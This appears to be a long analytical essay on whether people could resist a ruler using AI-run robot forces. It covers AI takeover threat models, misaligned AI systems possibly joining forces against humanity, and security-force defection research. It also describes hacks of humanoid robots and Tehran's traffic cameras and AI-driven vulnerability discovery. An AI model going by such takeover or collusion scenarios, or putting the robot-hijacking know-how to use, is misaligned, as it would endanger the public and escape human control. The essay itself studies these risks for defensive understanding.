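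He thinks people could defend themselves if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold. Some police forces today have strong national command structures and others are local. Governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis company, or choose locally developed and open-source technology. He also distrusts top-down defences, such as a system that watches everyone for signs of danger, because a powerful AI could take them over and use them to attack.

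Buterin is more optimistic than many security experts about defending against hacking. An attacker who had the only superintelligent bug-finder would discover plenty of flaws at first. But if developers had similar tools, they could find the flaws before releasing their software, and he expects defenders to end up with a strong advantage. That would hurt human resisters if a ruler had already won, since the ruler could use the same tools to fix flaws in the robots' software.

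In the repost *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that such defences might prevent a sudden and total victory, but he doesn't think they would win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones produced in the United States and China. Buterin, more modestly, thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose.

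Kokotajlo and Buterin also disagree about top-down defence. Kokotajlo points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He thinks the important thing is to make sure the most powerful AI systems are trustworthy. He also doubts that any friendly AI would be good enough to build Buterin's defences, since the leading companies might have merged or crushed their competitors by then. Even if a friendly AI were only six months behind, he thinks it might still lose. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup study, replied that a six-month lag seemed fine if the physical infrastructure took years to build.

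Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote that study, thought local police robots in the United States would be no match for the national military. He saw more hope in having AI systems from different companies run different military units. But he worried that these systems might all be misaligned and join forces against humanity. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans, who could offer a reward to any AI that informed on the others. Finnveden favoured making such offers, but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover.

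The researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Police robots would have the same problem, since five designs from five companies might have different motors, cameras and software but AI models that made the same mistakes. In that case, the table's figure of 0.12% would be far too low, and a ruler might not find out until several designs failed together.

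Kokotajlo seems right that secure computers are not enough against an enemy with a much bigger army. Buterin's local forces would be most useful before anyone had won, because a would-be ruler would have to defeat or win over each of them separately. Once in power, the ruler would have good reason to disband them. If the ruler's own robots were split into five forces with separate designs and commanders, they would be hard to stop with one attack, but one of the commanders might turn on the ruler. Putting all five under a single command system would solve that problem, but a flaw in that system could then stop all of them.

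## How often human forces defect, and which people machines still need

A ruler who replaces soldiers with robots to avoid defection accepts the risk that the robots share a flaw. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how often soldiers and police defect during uprisings, which is less often than the famous cases suggest. It also depends on who still has to look after the robots, because those people can defect too.

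### Counting defections

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 nonviolent and violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

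Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only if the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. By this measure, forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without a large-scale defection. In many of Europe's revolutions of 1989, they note, civilians or officials shifted their loyalty when the security forces did not. Those civilians and officials could still have done so if robots had replaced the police.

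Their most striking result is that defections multiply a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 46. The chance of success rises by less. If campaigns without defections had one success for every two failures, campaigns with defections would have 23 successes for every failure, and the chance of success would rise about threefold, from 33% to 96%. The estimate also rests on just 94 campaigns. Among 173 violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

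Stephan and Chenoweth's data did not clearly support their expectation that nonviolent campaigns cause more defections than violent ones. Their estimates imply about a 26% chance of large-scale defection for a nonviolent campaign and 19% for a violent one, if the campaign took place before the Cold War against a government halfway between autocracy and democracy, with no foreign backing or sanctions. This difference could be due to chance.

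Dworschak's *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (2020) defines defection more narrowly, counting only cases in which part of the security forces openly joins the opposition. Its data cover 144 campaigns in 91 countries, year by year, from 1981 to 2006. Such a defection happened in 22% of the years with data. Larger movements seem to win defections more often. According to Levine's notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns did so.

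### Standing idle and changing sides

A policeman who fires over the heads of a crowd and a regiment that joins the rebels are both disloyal, but a ruler can survive a good deal of the first kind of disloyalty. Older research often did not distinguish between the two. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016), a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, stated simply that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection.

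Later work involving two of the brief's three authors gives a more complicated answer. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new dataset. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to set off large-scale shifts in loyalty, but only of certain kinds: shirking, criticising the regime or voicing support for the opposition, and withdrawing support from the regime. Desertion and changing sides are more common when the campaign is violent.

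Dahl and colleagues explain the difference by how hard or dangerous it is for soldiers to repress, fight or leave. Soldiers may find it hard to live with shooting unarmed people, but standing idle in front of them is fairly safe. An armed enemy may kill soldiers who stay, and may also offer them somewhere to go.

Nonviolent resisters tend to get soldiers and police to shirk their duties, which weakens or disables the force, while violent resisters more often gain defectors and weapons. Robots that cannot shirk would therefore deprive peaceful resisters of the result they are most likely to achieve. Armed resisters would lose their recruits from the army but might still capture machines.

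### How rulers already keep their forces loyal

Many rulers fear their own officers more than they fear the public, so they arrange their armed forces to make a coup difficult (*coup-proofing*). They may create rival forces so that if one rebels, another can fight it (*counterbalancing*). They may also promote relatives and members of a favoured ethnic group, move commanders often, and discourage joint exercises.

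These measures can backfire in an uprising. Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of them, which may help explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly. Dworschak gives the example of Tunisia, where President Ben Ali kept the army small and short of money. In 2011 the units least able to deal with large protests defected first, and others soon joined them or stood idle.

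Dictators with more personal control over their security forces have faced fewer major nonviolent uprisings. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) measured this control for each dictator from 1946 to 2010, for instance by whether he chose senior officers himself or created a loyal paramilitary force. Such uprisings began in 3.8% of the years studied, and one standard deviation more personal control lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When an uprising did begin, personally loyal forces repressed it more harshly, although this effect was strongest in the first year and had roughly vanished by the fifth.

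Saddam Hussein, for example, filled his Special Republican Guard with men from favoured tribes and his home region of Tikrit, and his younger son led it. Its members could expect to lose a great deal if he fell, so they had little reason to change sides. But favouring some units can alienate the rest. In Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011 the security forces split, and Chin and colleagues argue that such splits tend to produce stalemate or civil war instead of democracy.

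Rulers can also divide their forces by job. Dworschak calls this *differentiation* and distinguishes it from counterbalancing. The government trains and equips one force for riots, say, and another for conventional war. Soldiers don't like fighting on the losing side, so a force that knows how to handle a crowd is more likely to expect victory and stay loyal. The measure of differentiation is

2√*j* + Σ*s*²

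where *j* is the number of separate ground forces and *s* is each one's share of the personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. A country with five forces, one holding 70% of the personnel and the other four 7.5% each, scores almost 5.

Raising the differentiation score from 3 to 5 cuts the predicted chance of defection in a given year of a campaign from 76% to 14%. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* lists this as a main point about "an average country", but Dworschak's prediction is for a country with a very low risk of a coup (−4, in data that run from −4.5 to 7.7). At the median risk, Dworschak's published coefficients imply a much smaller fall, from about 42% to 16%. Where the risk of a coup is very high, dividing the forces probably makes defection more likely. A score of 5 is also above the median of 4.3, so "moderate"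 differentiation is more than most of these governments had.

Dworschak warns that adjusting for differences between countries is a weak way to establish a cause. Rich, well-run states may both specialise their police and give them fewer reasons to rebel, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. Still, a dictator with secure control of the army could perhaps get much of the benefit of robots by building a good riot police force.

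### Do defections win campaigns, or follow the winners?

Soldiers who want to be on the winning side will join campaigns that were going to win anyway, which could make defection look more important than it is. Suppose that defection has no effect on who wins, and that 40 out of 100 campaigns are popular. Popular campaigns win 80% of the time and attract defectors 60% of the time, while unpopular ones win 20% of the time and attract defectors 10% of the time. Campaigns with defectors will still win 68% of the time, and those without only 34%.

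Stephan and Chenoweth could not rule this out. They counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so their data don't show whether soldiers defected before or after victory became likely. They also acknowledge that the data omit movements that were crushed early. Dahl et al. (2021) argue that a movement's expected chance of success influences whether it chooses violence or nonviolence, so nonviolent campaigns may do well partly because movements with many potential supporters choose them.

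Security forces that face uprisings are not a random sample either. If people stay at home when they expect the police to shoot, the most loyal forces will seldom be tested. Chin and colleagues report that nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. The 22% figure may therefore overstate how readily a typical dictator's forces would change sides. It may also be out of date, since *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001.

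Some of the effect is probably real. Peace Science Digest points out that a defection can both result from a movement's likely victory and make that victory more likely, because each unit that leaves makes the regime look weaker to the others. Robots loyal only to the regime would prevent these successive defections. A movement could still win by other means, such as a general strike, and some of the campaigns that attracted defectors might have won that way.

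### Madagascar and Iran

On 11 October 2025, after just over two weeks of protests against Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, an army unit called CAPSAT turned against him. Its officers declared that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters, and urged other units to refuse orders to shoot. Rajoelina reportedly left the country the next day and lost the presidency. CAPSAT's support for a revolt in 2009 had brought him to power, and according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), he had tried to prevent a similar revolt against himself by placing loyalists in other units.

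CAPSAT may have had motives besides conscience. Rose Mumanya, a political risk analyst, told DW that its leaders had close links to business elites who had come to doubt that Rajoelina served their interests. Mumanya feared that a successful coup would benefit those elites instead of the public.

Iran's forces behaved very differently three months later. Protests over economic hardship began in December 2025 and spread across the country. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly ordered security forces to "show no mercy" (The Washington Times, 2026, citing The New York Times). Amnesty International found that the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia, the police and plain-clothes agents all took part in the crackdown, firing at protesters from streets and rooftops. The worst massacres came on 8 and 9 January 2026. EA WorldView reports that the killings had scattered the demonstrations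 by 12 January.

The exact death toll from Iran's January protests is unknown. The authorities admit to more than 3,100 deaths, according to DW. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) lists 6,479 confirmed deaths by the end of January, with another 17,091 under review, and some media reports give figures as high as 30,000. Police were still making arrests long afterwards, and by September they had arrested 6,000 people over the protests, according to the police chief (The Express Tribune, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026).

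Some individuals may have refused to shoot, but too few to stop the killing. Others showed a milder disloyalty by leaking information. Iran International, an opposition outlet, reported at least 12,000 deaths based on figures leaked from the president's office and the Supreme National Security Council. It thought the scale of the killing had shaken the consciences of people inside the system.

Iran had several forces with experience of internal repression, as Dworschak's argument implies a ruler should, but one case can't show that this kept them loyal. It does show that a ruler can use human forces to carry out a massacre. Robots could hardly have been more obedient than Iran's forces were, but in Madagascar obedient robots might have kept the president in office.

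### The people behind the machines

CAPSAT manages the army's personnel, administration, logistics and technical services. It is not a front-line combat unit, so it is more like the staff of an automated enforcement system than like riot police. A ruler who replaced every police officer with machines would still depend on such staff, unless AI could do their jobs too.

| People | What they control | If they stop helping | If they change sides |
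|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Software and updates | Faults go uncorrected | A hidden fault or secret loyalty may reach every robot |
| Operators | Dispatch and monitoring | Alarms go unanswered | Patrols go to the wrong places |
| Repair crews | Maintenance and spare parts | The fleet shrinks over weeks or months | One depot may lose many robots |
| Suppliers | Components and replacement machines | Shortages begin when stocks run out | Tampered parts enter the fleet |
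| Credential holders | The passwords and keys that authorise orders | Orders that need their approval stall | They may capture the fleet |

Most of these people would never face a crowd. A technician may find it easier to repair a robot than to fire a rifle, even if the robot will do the shooting, so the sight of unarmed protesters may have less effect. The Iranian leaks suggest that distance doesn't remove every moral objection. But a technician would also see that the robots were still controlling the streets, so he would have less reason than a wavering soldier to think the regime was about to fall.

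Refusal would often take effect more slowly as well. Soldiers who stay in their barracks are off the streets that day, but when a repair crew stays home, the robots keep patrolling until they break down. In 2008 a network engineer for San Francisco refused to give up the passwords that controlled the city's computer network. Other administrators were locked out for about twelve days, but the network kept running.

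Active sabotage can be much faster. In 2000 a former contractor on the computerised sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, repeatedly interfered with its pumping stations, spilling about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. Staff at first mistook the problems for ordinary faults in a new system. The local council had turned the contractor down for a job, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

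One person with a grudge and inside knowledge caused damage across a whole district. The saboteur had already left the job, so a ruler would have to worry about former staff as well as current ones. But investigators found the culprit, and the council regained control of its system. A dictator's engineers could expect far worse than two years in prison, which would deter many of them.

### Few enough to watch, powerful enough to matter

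Suppose a ruler replaces 50,000 police officers with robots that need 500 essential staff. The ruler could pay each of them ten times a police officer's wage and still spend a tenth as much on wages. The ruler could also have all 500 investigated in depth, house them together, watch their families and make sure that they would lose everything if the regime fell, which nobody can do for 50,000 police officers.

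If 1% of a police force of 50,000 is disloyal, the ruler has 500 disloyal officers and may barely notice. If an automated system is run by 500 staff, each with an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is over 99%, and one might be enough to do serious harm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require staff so reliable that only about one in 9,700 was disloyal. If only 20 staff could do serious harm, the chance that at least one of them was disloyal would be about 18%, even at 1% each.

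Hiring relatives works less well for engineering jobs than for riot policing. Chin and colleagues argue that loyal but less competent forces can still suppress protests, because shooting at unarmed people mainly requires loyalty. Keeping thousands of robots working takes technical skill, which a dictator's relatives may lack.

A ruler could also require several people to approve any important command. This protects against sabotage, but it gives more power to anyone who simply refuses. Imagine three credential holders, each with an independent 10% chance of being disloyal in a crisis:

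| Approvals needed | Chance that disloyal holders can issue a command | Chance that disloyal holders can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two approvals looks like the best compromise, and it also forces a would-be traitor to find a partner, risking exposure as a coup plotter does. But three people who work together every day may not decide independently. Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, surveyed Liberian soldiers about situations in which respecting human rights conflicted with obeying civilian authorities, and found that they put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals first. If a small technical team behaved the same way, its members might all stay loyal to the ruler or all defect together.

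McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, examine an older form of this problem, in which armed forces strong enough to protect a state can also threaten it. They argue that the danger is often smaller than it looks, because officers who overthrow a government must then defeat its enemies themselves. Engineers who seized a robot fleet would face those enemies too, but could use the robots to fight them. Engineers who only shut the fleet down would not have the robots to protect them, and might hesitate if they feared the resisters as much as the ruler.

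## Whether cameras and robots can be hacked and taken over

An engineer who turns against the ruler already has access to the robots' software, but other resisters have to break in. Researchers have taken control of commercial robots, and a foreign intelligence service used a capital city's traffic cameras against the government that owned them. Domestic resisters have achieved less. A ruler with strong AI could find and repair many of the flaws that made these intrusions possible, so resisters' chances would depend heavily on how long such flaws went unrepaired.

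### Robots in the laboratory

The Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid robot called the G1. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart, studied its software and recorded its network traffic. The robot encrypted its settings with a key that never changed, so anyone who extracted the key could read them. It also stayed connected to outside servers and regularly sent them data without notifying its owner.

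Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that all Unitree G1 robots had the same secret keys, which also worked on other Unitree humanoids and some of the company's four-legged robots. The robots also failed to check incoming data, so anyone who knew the keys and stood close enough could take full control of a robot's computer. An intruder could then probably capture the robot, not just disable it.

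A key shared across a fleet, like any shared flaw, exposes every robot at once, but manufacturers can avoid sharing keys. Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots separate keys, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots.

Sabouri adds that an attack on the Unitree flaw could spread as a worm from one robot to others within radio range. If each hacked robot broke into one more every hour, the worm would take over a fleet of 1,000 in about ten hours. Because the radio link has a short range, a ruler could slow the worm by keeping squads in separate depots. Researchers have demonstrated this attack, but not an outbreak among working police robots.

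A hacked robot might also give an intruder a way into the systems that control it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking program on the G1's own computer, where it mapped the manufacturer's servers and planned attacks on them. The servers rejected an anonymous login. The researchers chose not to try credentials recovered from the robot, so nobody knows whether those would have worked.

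Some of their claims go further than their evidence. They warn that the G1 could secretly record meetings, but the messages they captured contained data on its battery, joints and software, and they couldn't confirm that sound or video left the robot. One of their tables lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their main finding. Alias Robotics, the company behind both assessments, also develops the kind of AI program that they recommend as a defence. They rate the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots may be less secure.

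There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey that reported no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid. Of the roughly 130 publications that Sabouri reviewed, only 15 tested anything on four-legged robots directly, and most of the rest concerned cars, drones or industrial machines. Researchers also have advantages that resisters may lack. They own the robot, can take as long as they like and don't have to worry about the police. But few people have had much reason to attack humanoids so far, because so few are in use.

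Disabling a walking robot may be easier than taking it over. Sabouri notes that four-legged robots must correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make one miss a step on the stairs. A robot that balances using its onboard computer should be less affected by a slow link to its operator, though. Protections for communication links are already in use, but most protections for a robot's perception or its operators are still experimental. A failure could also hurt bystanders, since a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second can cause severe injuries.

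### Tehran's traffic cameras

Attackers have hacked cameras in several recent wars. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei* (Srivastava, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending their pictures to its own servers, citing two people familiar with the matter. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives a similar account from two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation.

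Berman (2026) explains in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that Israeli intelligence used the cameras to work out his bodyguards' addresses, their shifts and whom they protected. One camera happened to show where the guards parked. Software sorted through far more material than analysts could have watched, and the guards' movements helped to reveal Khamenei's. On the morning of the strike, the attackers also disrupted mobile phones on the street so that anyone trying to warn the guards would get a busy signal.

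The cameras were one of several sources. The CIA had a human source who provided key intelligence, and Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that cameras are especially useful for confirming a target's identity before a strike.

Iran's government had plenty of warning that its cameras could be hacked. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuse inside Tehran's Evin prison. In June 2025, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the city's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's top security council, injuring the president. Three months later a senior member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said publicly that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel", and Israel apparently kept control of them after that.

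Nobody has publicly explained how the intruders got in. Many cameras around the world are exposed to the internet with weak passwords or none. A security researcher, Paul Marrapese, counted nearly three million such feeds in 2026, almost 2,000 of them in Iran. Government cameras usually sit on private networks, and another researcher, Matt Brown, suspects that Israel had to break into one of these networks, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. Getting inside is the hard part, because the designers of such networks often assume that no enemy will get that far, so the cameras may not ask for a password at all. One disloyal insider can be enough to give an attacker access, and an intelligence agency can also tamper with equipment before delivery. Sanctions made Iran more vulnerable by pushing it towards older systems and pirated software.

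Iran had put up tens of thousands of these cameras in response to waves of protest, and it uses cameras in the subway to identify women without headscarves. Conor Healy, of the surveillance research publication IPVM, told Kang and Mednick that such systems may make authoritarian leaders more visible to the people trying to kill them. The problem could grow as cameras do more of the analysis themselves. Some now send digital descriptions of faces along with the video, so a hacker would get identifications as well as pictures.

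Tehran's cameras could still serve the regime after they were hacked. If the reports are right, Israel had access to them throughout January 2026, when Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters. An intruder who wants information has good reason to leave the cameras running, and the owner can go on using them too. Israel also needed aircraft to act on what it learned. Resisters who hacked a camera network this way could find out where patrols were and who commanded them, which would help them evade the system, but the robots would still be on the streets.

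Such access may not last once fighting begins. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites Israeli sources who said that the feeds lost value after the first bombs, because people abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet across the country, its usual response to unrest. Uren suspects that successful hacking limits itself because it pushes the victim towards such drastic measures. A government with human police can still send them out after cutting the internet, but a ruler whose robots need a network would have to keep at least a private one running, and an intruder might already be on it.

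During the attack, someone also used a popular Iranian prayer app to send messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. Uren thinks the app was more useful as a source of users' locations. Such messages would be pointless against a robot force, but the locations of its technicians might be very valuable.

### Resisters without a state

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans more closely resemble the resisters in question. They have opposed President Alexander Lukashenko since 2020, when his government crushed mass protests. In DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*, a member said they all worked in technology but were not professional hackers. Donations later allowed some to hack full-time, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*. They divide the work so that someone who writes code for an attack may not know its target, which limits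 what the police can learn from an arrest.

Their biggest successes were thefts of data. They took the national passport database and the work histories of police officers. DW confirmed their access to the passport database by having them look up a staff member, whose record reproduced a typing error in the passport. CEPA, a policy institute, says the stolen data also covered police and secret service vehicles and ten years of emergency calls, with the personal details of people who had informed on neighbours and co-workers. The group helped create the Black Map, a collection of such data.

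These leaks could deter informers, who had expected to stay anonymous. They also took away some of the security forces' anonymity, though it's hard to say how many officers behaved differently as a result. Publishing names would have no effect on robots, but it might matter a great deal to the few hundred engineers and operators behind them, since resisters could then appeal to them, shame them or threaten them.

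The group's attacks on the state railway aimed to disrupt operations instead. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered in Belarus, the hackers disrupted some train schedules and online ticket sales. Their spokeswoman, Yuliana Shemetovets, told SecurityWeek that they had also got into the signalling and control system but left it alone for safety reasons. Just after Russia invaded Ukraine in February, the hackers said they had disabled equipment that routed trains, stopping some in Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2022), could not verify this, although a former railway worker said the systems in two of the cities were paralysed.

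Schrijver and Ducheine, in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator, credit the first attack with disrupting the Russian build-up. Shemetovets said at the time that it was too early to know whether the attack had affected the troops. Russia still invaded a month later, and Lukashenko stayed in power. The attacks degraded a railway for a while and the thefts yielded a lot of information, but neither disabled the security forces.

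In 2022 an Iranian exile group, the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, said it had hacked over 5,000 surveillance cameras in Tehran. The Times of Israel's *Iranian dissident group says it hacked 5,000 surveillance cameras in Tehran* mentions reports of disruption to government cameras that day. Israel and the exiles may have accessed some of the same cameras, but only Israel is known to have spent years using the footage to develop a plan it could carry out. Resisters with good hackers may still lack the analysts and weapons to make much use of their access.

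### Finding flaws and repairing them

All these intrusions depended on weaknesses that the owners could, in principle, have fixed. A ruler with strong AI could search its own systems for these weaknesses day and night, but resisters with AI could search them too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once both sides are investing enough.

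A simple example shows why. Suppose a robot's software has 100 serious flaws. Each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw, independently of the other side, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the average number of usable flaws is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
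|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25.0 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding flaws, attackers find very few. As both improve, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed. Defenders start to close flaws faster than attackers can exploit them only once both sides can find most of them. But an attacker may need just one flaw, and by that standard defenders are no safer when both sides find 99% of flaws than when neither could find more than 1%. They become safer than that only as both sides improve beyond 99%.

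Repair is the weak point of this argument. If both sides find 99% of the 100 flaws but the defender repairs only half of those it finds, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws, twice as many as in the worst row of the table. Slow repair also leaves flaws open to attack. A ruler that finds ten serious flaws a week and takes two weeks to repair each will have about 20 known but unrepaired flaws at any time. New software adds more flaws, so the supply never quite runs out unless the ruler stops changing its robots.

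### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix their software before others had similar tools.

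Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The model also searched over 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

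Even heavily guarded systems had vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing in June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, SecurityWeek reported. An unnamed official gave a milder account in The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, saying that the model had identified some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time.

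Repairs have gone much more slowly. By May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some asked the company to slow down. The security company VulnCheck's analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 reported findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had published 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Between early September and early November, the number of reported findings grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, about 4% of the published findings were fixed.

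These numbers are disputed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. It also questioned how the share of confirmed findings could rise to 94% while duplicates increased. Anthropic (2026) counts duplicates as true findings on its dashboard, which partly explains the discrepancy. The developer of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of the 34 reports he had examined and rated six others as minor. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, notes that Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check its findings.

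The count of 217 probably misses some repairs. Anthropic says developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and VulnCheck itself traced about twice as many flaws to Anthropic as the company lists as fixed. Even so, finding flaws has clearly become easier much faster than fixing them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, more searching could be helping attackers for now.

A ruler might fix flaws far better than open-source volunteers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses fixing their own code, and a ruler that owned its robots' software would have the same advantage. Defenders' tools are also improving. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos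 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

But security flaws are harder to fix in robots and cameras than in browsers. Mayoral-Vilches writes that robot makers often leave known flaws unfixed for years. Marrapese found that millions of cameras carried an identifier that helped intruders locate them, and no software update can change it. A ruler who took over a city would inherit many such devices and might have to replace them one by one.

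### What a proof can guarantee

A ruler could try to escape the race with formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification. A 64-byte message can take about 10¹⁵⁴ values, so nobody could test a robot's response to each one. A proof can cover them all by reasoning about the program's structure.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, or core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of flaws that attackers commonly use. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Later proofs showed that seL4 keeps programs apart, so an intruder in one can't read or change another without permission.

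DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards (2017) describe it in *The HACMS program*. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified the most important parts and used seL4 to isolate much of the rest. Before the rebuild, professional hackers had been able to take over the vehicles. In one test of the rebuilt helicopter, the hackers started with control of its camera software and could crash that software but could not reach the flight controls.

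This would make an automated enforcement system much harder to capture, although resisters could still disable parts of it. For example, an intruder who broke into a patrol robot's camera could blind the robot but not drive it. With strong AI writing the proofs, a ruler might verify far more code than human experts ever could.

However, a proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification itself may be unsafe. Suppose it says that a robot must obey any order signed with the fleet's secret key. Engineers could prove that the software does this, but the fleet would still have the G1's weakness if every robot carried the same key.

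The seL4 proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as documented. In 2018 researchers published two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that let programs read data they should not have been able to access, even if the software had no bugs. The proofs did not cover leaks through timing, which Spectre uses. A tampered chip would violate their assumptions about the hardware.

Formal verification also cannot stop someone from controlling a robot with a stolen password, since the robot will carry out those commands just as it would the ruler's. People who hold credentials may therefore become more valuable to resisters, because verification has removed other ways of breaking in.

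Learned components are the hardest to verify. Engineers can state precisely that a robot must never exceed a certain speed, but they can't mathematically define "a woman who looks like the one in the database" for every face, angle and lighting condition, so they have no complete specification to prove the software against. They can put verified software around the learned part to limit what it may do, for instance by stopping the robot from entering a building without a signed order, but the robot could still make bad decisions within those limits. Proofs therefore protect the chain of command much better than they protect the robot's own decisions.

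### Who has the better AI

If the ruler's AI finds 99% of the 100 flaws in the earlier example and the resisters' AI finds 30%, the resisters have on average 0.3 flaws to use and a 26% chance of having at least one. These estimates favor the resisters because they assume that the two AI systems find flaws independently. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one can, the resisters can use only flaws that the ruler hasn't yet repaired. If the resisters have the stronger AI and the ruler has the weaker one, the resisters have about 69 usable flaws.

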